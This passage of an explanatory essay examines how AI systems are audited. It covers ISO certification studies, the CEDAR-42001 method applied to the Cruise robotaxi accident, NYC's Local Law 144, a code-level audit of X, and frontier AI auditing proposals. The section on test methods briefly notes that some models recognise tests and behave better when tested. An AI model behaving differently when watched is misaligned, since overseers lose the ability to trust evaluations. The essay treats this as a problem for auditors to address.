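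Two studies of medical device factories are more directly relevant to audits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects these factories' processes. *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance* (Gray, Anand and Roth, 2015) uses the inspection results to compare certified factories with similar uncertified ones. Factories certified early complied better than the uncertified ones, and those certified late had a smaller advantage. Compliance also deteriorated in the years after certification.

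In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), Ball, Siemsen and Shah tested whether inspection results predict product recalls. They studied 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Inspection results were highly predictive, but only when the investigator was visiting the factory for the first time. Regardless of the inspection result, the risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third. The researchers suspect that factories relax once they know their investigator. The study is some of the best evidence that examining a process can reveal something about the product, but it also shows that repeat visits by the same investigator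 can make the examination less informative.

### How far the results apply to AI

These results suggest that AI companies with working procedures are likely to build better systems, on average, than companies without them. The size of the effect will probably be different, however, so the 20 per cent reduction in injuries from OHSAS 18001 does not mean that ISO/IEC 42001 will reduce harm by the same amount.

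Everyone understands how a safety rule requiring a guard over a blade prevents injuries, but a rule requiring someone to review the training data works only if the reviewer recognises what is missing and the new data change the model as intended. People harmed by AI systems are also harder to find than injured employees, who are on the premises and whose injuries US firms report to the government in a standard form. A tenant whose message was sent to the wrong queue by an AI system may never learn why the plumber came late. Management systems depend on information about failures, so an organisation that uses AI has to work harder to collect it.

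The decline in compliance after certification is a greater worry for AI because developers replace models so often. Early results may also be misleading. Even if the first companies to obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certificates turn out to have better systems than their competitors, the medical device study suggests that later adopters may have less of an advantage.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) reported a more encouraging result in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*. They studied 211 US manufacturers and found that safety improved after certification, and improved more in firms whose operations were complex and closely interdependent. AI products that combine models, data and software from several suppliers have these features too. However, the manufacturers presumably understood their machines much better than developers understand large models.

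### CEDAR-42001 and the conformity verdict

Auditors could learn more from process evidence if they recorded more than whether an organisation conforms. *CEDAR-42001*, which three researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published in June 2026, proposes a way to do this for AI that controls machines such as robots and vehicles. It splits clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions and handles each one in two stages.

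In the first stage, an assessor records the evidence, and 26 rules turn the assessor's judgements into a verdict: conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor or major nonconformity, or "not assessed". The second stage leaves this verdict alone and adds four things to it:

- Location. The assessor assigns the finding to the organisation's governance or to one of seven layers of the machine, such as sensing, decision-making or human supervision.
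- Maturity. The assessor scores the practice from 0 to 4 for traceability, use in daily work, monitoring, improvement and coordination across layers. Further rules turn the scores into one of five levels and identify what is keeping the practice from the next level.
- Target. The rules set a minimum level, which is higher where a failure could do more damage.
- Action. They recommend a correction, an improvement or a search for missing evidence.

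The separation is sensible because a company cannot use good maturity scores to excuse a nonconformity, and a certifier does not have to fail a company for missing a target the standard does not set.

The researchers first tried the method on a fictional robot company, Meridian Robotics. They gave it strong mechanical safety, including an independent emergency stop, but weak control of its AI. For example, nobody monitored the model's performance in use, and the management system did not cover the network that carried stop messages to the robots. Of the 159 answers, 143 conformed, but only 49 of those reached "high assurance", which required an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination.

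That result shows that conformity and maturity can differ, but not how often they do. The researchers wrote the company's documents, scored them and chose the threshold. When they tried four other calculations, the share with high assurance ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent. The case also shows that a management standard contains little about the machine. The assessors assigned 127 of the 159 answers to governance and only 32 to the seven layers combined.

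### The Cruise robotaxi incident

The researchers also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software then ran a routine for pulling over after a collision, and the taxi moved off with the pedestrian underneath. Investigators later criticised both the technology and the company's communication about the accident.

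From public records, *CEDAR-42001* could answer 51 of the 159 questions. Fifty of the answers were nonconformities. They were concentrated in four places.

| Location | Concern | Recommended work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | Incomplete communication, escalation and management review | Controls on disclosure and accountability |
| Sensing and perception | The taxi lost track of the pedestrian beneath it | Test perception in a wider range of scenarios |
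| Decision-making and control | The taxi pulled over when it should have stayed still | Check the control software and add a safe stationary state |
| Human supervision | Remote staff may have lacked the time or authority to prevent the movement | Hold the vehicle until a person confirms that it can move |

An ordinary list of nonconformities could have rated both the poor communication and the decision to pull over as "major". With the added information, the communication problem goes to managers and the decision to pull over goes to software engineers. The added information also distinguishes where the harm occurred, the moving vehicle, from the weaknesses that led to it.

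The case does not show that an audit would have predicted the accident. The assessors knew what had gone wrong and used the same public reports to score the company and to interpret the scores. Reports on an accident describe failures, so 50 nonconformities out of 51 answered questions is not an estimate of how well Cruise was run. The other 108 questions were unanswered because the public record lacked the information, though Cruise may have had evidence. The case also cannot show whether ISO/IEC 42001 prevents accidents, because the standard came out two months after the accident.

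A fairer test would use documents from several robotaxi companies, all written before any accident, and assessors who did not know which company later had one. Even then, the method would not replace technical tests. It uses only audit evidence, which can suggest that someone should check the control software but cannot show whether the software is safe.

### What auditors evaluate

Technical tests have their own gaps. A system can fail even when each part works, because of how the parts interact with one another and with people. In their August 2026 review, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon looked for audits that cover these interactions. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. The table gives the share of the 58 that set out to assess each quality.

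| Quality | Share of documents |
| --- | --- |
| Technical performance | 69.0% |
| Transparency | 56.9% |
| Robustness | 48.3% |
| Fairness | 31.0% |
| Safety | 22.4% |
| Security | 20.7% |
| Compatibility between parts | 10.3% |
| Oversight | 6.9% |

Forty documents assessed technical performance, but only 13 assessed safety and 4 assessed oversight. Davis and colleagues had excluded audits that covered only the model, so these documents were the most likely to cover more than that. Even so, some measured only the model and described the result as the system's performance. For example, one audit of software for diagnosing melanoma was described as examining whole systems but reported measures such as the models' sensitivity.

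The figures describe research papers more than working audits, since almost two-thirds of the documents proposed or outlined an audit without applying an existing method. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed two years of work, and some papers may have covered safety under another name, such as robustness. Still, a buyer who hears that auditors have tested a system should ask what they tested, because they probably measured the model's accuracy and quite possibly did not examine the consequences of its errors.

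Davis and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, although aviation has audited how parts work together since the 1960s. Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to respond to its errors. The crashes show that having a procedure is not enough, and critics of process audits could point out that they happened in one of the most heavily audited industries in the world. But they don't show that procedures are useless, because commercial flying is also extremely safe and the inadequate review was a failure to follow a sound process.

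AI auditors could also adopt aviation auditors' rule of testing at the level of the claim. If the housing association claims that its assistant gets urgent repairs done on time, someone has to send test messages through the whole service and see when a plumber would arrive, not just test how the model sorts messages.

### Test methods in 2022 and since

Auditors have relied on process evidence partly because they had little other evidence. After a workshop in October 2021, Berghoff and colleagues rated how well auditors could examine seven aspects of AI systems, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully). The group included staff from the TÜV inspection companies, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Traceability, risk management and some parts of performance scored best because auditors could adapt older methods for them. Security, safety,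 robustness and interpretability needed the most work. The scores were rough estimates based on experience, and the group thought breakthroughs allowing full audits were unlikely in the near future.

Auditors now have many more tests, including the dozens that Forster and colleagues selected for trials, and can run many of them automatically. They now mainly lack methods for examining human oversight and thresholds for a good enough result. Some models can also recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, more tests of the same kind will not help, and auditors need records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

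### Audit as a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made the best-known case against relying on process in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. He argued that as organisations became too large and complex to inspect directly, auditors began checking their systems of control instead. Organisations responded by making themselves easy to audit, producing the policies and records that auditors look for. Audits could then reassure the public without anyone establishing that the work itself had improved. When an audited organisation failed, people usually demanded more auditing and seldom asked whether auditing worked.

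Power described two ways this can go wrong. An organisation may keep its audit paperwork separate from its real work, which carries on as before. Or the audit may come to dominate the work, so that staff neglect whatever the auditors do not measure. Both could easily happen with AI. A team might write its impact assessments the week before an audit, or spend so long on documents that nobody reads users' complaints.

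Evidence from older standards partly supports the argument. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms often adopt management standards to look legitimate and change little internally. Some medical device factories may also have prepared mainly for the certificate, which would explain the decline in their compliance. But certification reduced injuries by 20 per cent, which suggests that it is more than a ritual.

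Defenders of documented procedures reply that records make failures traceable. When a system harms someone, investigators can find out which version was running, who approved it and what they knew. Records also give an auditor claims to check. Meridian's invented documents listed some controls as implemented, but its operational records showed no sign of them. An auditor could find the false claim only because the company had written it down. The reply is good, but traceability helps mainly after the harm, and only if the company keeps honest records and lets investigators see them.

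Auditors can also check whether a procedure has become a formality by asking how many releases it has stopped or changed in the past year. If the answer is none out of 120, either the developers are unusually good or the approvals mean very little. The auditor can then repeat the tests on a few approved releases, because test results are harder for an organisation to prepare in advance than documents.

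### Studies that would settle the question

Testing whether process evidence predicts how a system behaves is easier than explaining why it would. Two teams of assessors could separately grade about 100 systems from their process records alone, while independent testers measured the same systems in use. If the teams' grades disagreed or had little relation to the test results, buyers would have good reason to ignore them. A strong relation would make the grades useful, whatever its cause.

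Whether adopting a framework improves systems is harder to establish. SCARPI has had no trial, and the Carnegie Mellon pilots tested whether people could use that framework, not whether it improved systems. The most convincing study would be a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit organisations that use the same kind of system, such as software for screening job applicants, and that all want to adopt the framework. They would draw lots to decide which organisations start immediately and which wait three years. Testers who did not know the result of the draw would measure every system before the start and every six months afterwards, using cases the developers had never seen. They would record error rates for each group of people, serious incidents, and how long each fault took to correct after it was discovered.

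Three years would be long enough to see whether any benefit faded. The researchers should keep organisations that abandon the framework in their original groups, because they probably differ from the rest. A third group could spend the same money on testing and repairs without a framework. If it improved just as much, the money and attention would explain the benefit.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 40 per cent of systems normally have a serious fault and the framework reduces this by a fifth, to 32 per cent. The researchers would need about 560 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the framework halved the share to 20 per cent, about 80 in each group would be enough. A small trial that found no difference would not prove that a framework was useless.

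The AI Act may offer a substitute for a randomised trial. Its obligations for most Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, and researchers could compare those systems with similar ones that fall just outside the high-risk category. This comparison would be less reliable, partly because many providers will make changes before the deadline. It would also need measurements of both groups from before those changes, so researchers would have to start collecting them soon.

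## Who should audit and what access they need

Any trial of an audit framework would need testers who could examine every system and had no stake in the results, but auditors rarely have both access and independence. SMACTR uses employees, who have access but share the company's interests. The Carnegie Mellon procedure uses more independent outsiders, who depend on what the organisation shows them.

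Auditors can have several kinds of access. Black-box access lets them send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the code and the inside of the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives them information beyond the system itself, such as its documentation and details of how people use it.

### What fails without access

Missing access does different damage in each phase of an audit.

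| Phase | What the auditor needs | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoping | A list of the organisation's AI systems and how far staff rely on each | The organisation decides which systems the auditor hears about |
| Mapping | Engineers, managers and design records | The auditor cannot tell who made a decision or whether a component is still in use |
| Collecting artefacts | Training data, settings, logs and test reports | The auditor can list the gaps but not fill them |
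| Testing | The current version, with its real settings and realistic cases | The results may describe a system that nobody uses |
| Judgement | The limits that managers set, and their reasons | The auditor can apply only public criteria, such as the law |
| Follow-up | Records of each change, and the old version for comparison | The auditor cannot tell what caused an improvement |

Lack of inside access often affects testing least, as ProPublica's study of COMPAS showed, but it makes follow-up much harder. For example, a tenants' group might send test messages to the housing association before and after it retrains its repair model, and find that the miss rate for second-language messages fell from 9 to 4 per cent. The retraining may have worked, or dispatchers may have started reading those messages themselves, and the group can find out which only from the association's records.

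Employees can get all this evidence but may judge it too kindly. One compromise is that employees gather the evidence and an outsider rechecks a sample. If 8 of the employees' 40 test reports are wrong, an outsider who repeats 5 tests at random has about a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. Repeating 10 raises the chance to about 92 per cent. This saves the outsider a lot of work but still requires access to the data and model version that the employees used.

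### The code-level audit of X

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, had more access than most outsiders but much less than an employee. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, they studied the recommender system that chooses and ranks posts on X, formerly Twitter. X published much of the system's code in 2023 and a major update in 2025. The release runs to about 615,000 lines, but it leaves out the ranking models and the settings that X uses in production. The paper cites a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code.

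The auditors worked backwards from the timeline that users see:

1. They used X's public statements to list the components that X described as live or new.
2. They started from the code that assembles the timeline and followed its links to each of those components.
3. They set aside code that the current product never calls.
4. They traced every signal back to its source, or to the point where the trail left the release.
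5. They put each component in one of four classes and recorded every missing source as a "dead end".

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | A rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, without the values used in production | The 30 weights that combine predicted likes, replies and other reactions into a score |
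| III. Interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts that get extra routes to users |

In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The code that did this no longer runs, but the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status as an input. From the partial code, the auditors could show that paying for a checkmark may affect a post's reach, but not by how much or in which direction.

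They also found that Grok can label posts by political inclination. According to a comment in the code, the label doesn't affect recommendations, and the rest of the release is consistent with this. But the system can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts each viewer receives, and the release doesn't show what X does with those logs.

The auditors recorded 13 dead ends. For each, they named the component, the missing artefact and the question they could have answered with it. For the ranking weights, they lacked the production values, which would show which kinds of engagement X rewards. All 30 weights are zero by default, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must set the real values elsewhere. Ten of the 13 dead ends are in the two classes that are hardest to inspect.

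The code also contained 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define, but these belonged to code from 2023 that the current product never executes. Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that without the check in their third step, they would have reported on mechanisms that X no longer runs. An internal auditor could have asked an engineer whether the code was still in use.

They describe the list of dead ends as what SMACTR's mapping and artefact stages would produce if the auditors had no access to engineers, other stakeholders or undisclosed settings. The description fits the artefact stage well, since both procedures compare the documents an auditor has with those they need. It fits the mapping stage less well, because source code rarely shows who made each decision and why. Outsiders also have to request whatever is missing.

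The EU's Digital Services Act may help with such requests. It gives vetted researchers access to non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, although it does not mention source code. Researchers can ask for exactly what they need if they list the points where they could get no further. Platforms may still resist. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data.

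Even with more code, an auditor would need Grok's stored labels as well as the model and its prompts. Grok labels each post once and X stores the result, so running Grok again on the same post may produce a label different from the stored one. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. By January 2026 X had published a separate, rewritten version, which the audit does not cover.

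### New York City's Local Law 144

X chose to publish its code, whereas New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to make independent audits of commercial algorithms compulsory. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

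The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each sex and racial group, then divides each rate by the highest one. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, unless another law prevented it.

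For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from only 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from only 13 (about 3 per cent). The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own tool does. An employer without a report might have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation is true.

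The law's auditors had no financial stake in the employer apart from their fee, but this independence did not give them access to the tools they audited. Most employers lease their tools, and usually neither the employers nor their auditors can examine the vendor's training data or software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

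The published audits had serious gaps. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 they could find up to November 2024. Many lacked demographic data on some applicants, and some used test data. Missing data can change the verdict. Suppose that, in the example above, another 20 women had applied without stating their sex and the tool had rejected them all. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67.

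The published ratios probably overstate how fair the tools are. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the 386 ratios in the 13 different audit reports collected for *Null Compliance* were above 0.8, which looks good. But employers with poor results had a strong reason not to publish them, since a low ratio could invite a discrimination claim.

In June 2025 the then commissioner of the agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). The New York State Comptroller's audit, published that December, helps explain the low number of complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the agency (DLA Piper, *Critical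 audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency made too little use of the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and now has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect tougher enforcement. Connecticut drew on the New York law for rules that take effect in October 2027. Those rules require employers to notify people about their tools but do not require bias audits.

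New York City's Local Law 144 imposed only a weak form of compulsory auditing, because employers decided whether it applied to them and auditors had no right to inspect the vendors' systems. Its results are therefore poor evidence against compulsory audits in general. They do strongly suggest that an auditor's independence achieves little without access to the system, a clear scope and a regulator that can recognise a bad audit.

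### Frontier developers in 2026

Outsiders have even less of the access they need at the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how outsiders assessed these companies as of December 2025. Most had only black-box access, though a few government institutes had seen more, such as internal documents and the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Assessors usually worked under confidential contracts and depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. They may therefore worry that a company won't let them assess it again after a harsh report.

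The paper proposes that independent auditors verify the companies' safety and security claims using non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including its information security, its safety decisions and the models that only its staff use. Because audits differ so much in depth, every report would state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly assesses a particular system. The paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI.
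- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and more attention to risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 would take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. It is not feasible yet either.

The paper classes a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models as one of the first AAL-1 audits. The levels are useful because readers can learn from them how badly a company could have misled its auditor, which they can't learn from the word "independent". Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in greater demand for audits.

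Developers' own reviews come earlier than most outside assessments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the model stays in a sealed environment. Once staff can use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. At release, the company adds safeguards against misuse by outsiders.

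Reviewing a model before staff use it is especially valuable, because a capable model can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation even earlier, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats a full safety case with the rigor of those in aviation as an aspiration.

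There is some evidence that insiders at OpenAI can slow a launch. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. The committee's role is stronger than the one SMACTR gives its auditors. An outside auditor with access to the committee's records could check what problems the committee had found and whether OpenAI corrected them before release.

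### Proposed remedies and their drawbacks

Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to be accredited at several levels and in different specialities. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw accreditation. ISO/IEC 42006 already sets competence requirements for certifiers, but only for audits of management systems. Nobody yet knows which methods a competent frontier auditor should have mastered, so accreditation rules set now could exclude people from a field that has too few, or give weak auditors a credential. Starting with better-understood specialities, such as information security, seems sensible. New York's experience suggests that the supervisors need their own technical experts.

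Companies could protect their secrets by letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive records on site, under a confidentiality agreement. AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share at all. If the company supplies the summaries, auditors should compare some of them with the originals. Legal safe harbours would protect auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. Companies can object that every extra reader is another possible leak, and Bekavac and Mayer accept that publishing all of a platform's moderation rules would help people evade them. The risk of evasion is a better argument against publication than against confidential inspection. But confidentiality also means that the public has to trust conclusions without seeing the evidence.

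How to pay auditors is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay them. A fixed fee paid in advance removes any direct reward for a favourable verdict, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Under a stronger arrangement, companies would pay into a common fund, and a public body would assign auditors to companies and pay them from the fund. That body might know too little to match auditors to systems, and could assign a generalist to a highly specialised model. The paper also proposes waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. These would reduce conflicts of interest but temporarily keep some of the few people with the right skills out of work.

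Publishing an audit's scope would help readers see what it left out. Auditors could publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend creating a central register, using a standard format and preserving old reports, because some of New York's new audits had overwritten the previous year's. But a company can publish a narrow scope and rely on people not to read it, and companies that must publish their audits can avoid doing them for fear of lawsuits. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by setting a minimum scope and requiring every company to declare whether it uses a covered system. If New York had required such declarations, its investigators could have started with employers that declared a tool but had published no audit. Some employers would have made false declarations, but investigators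 would have had a specific statement to check.
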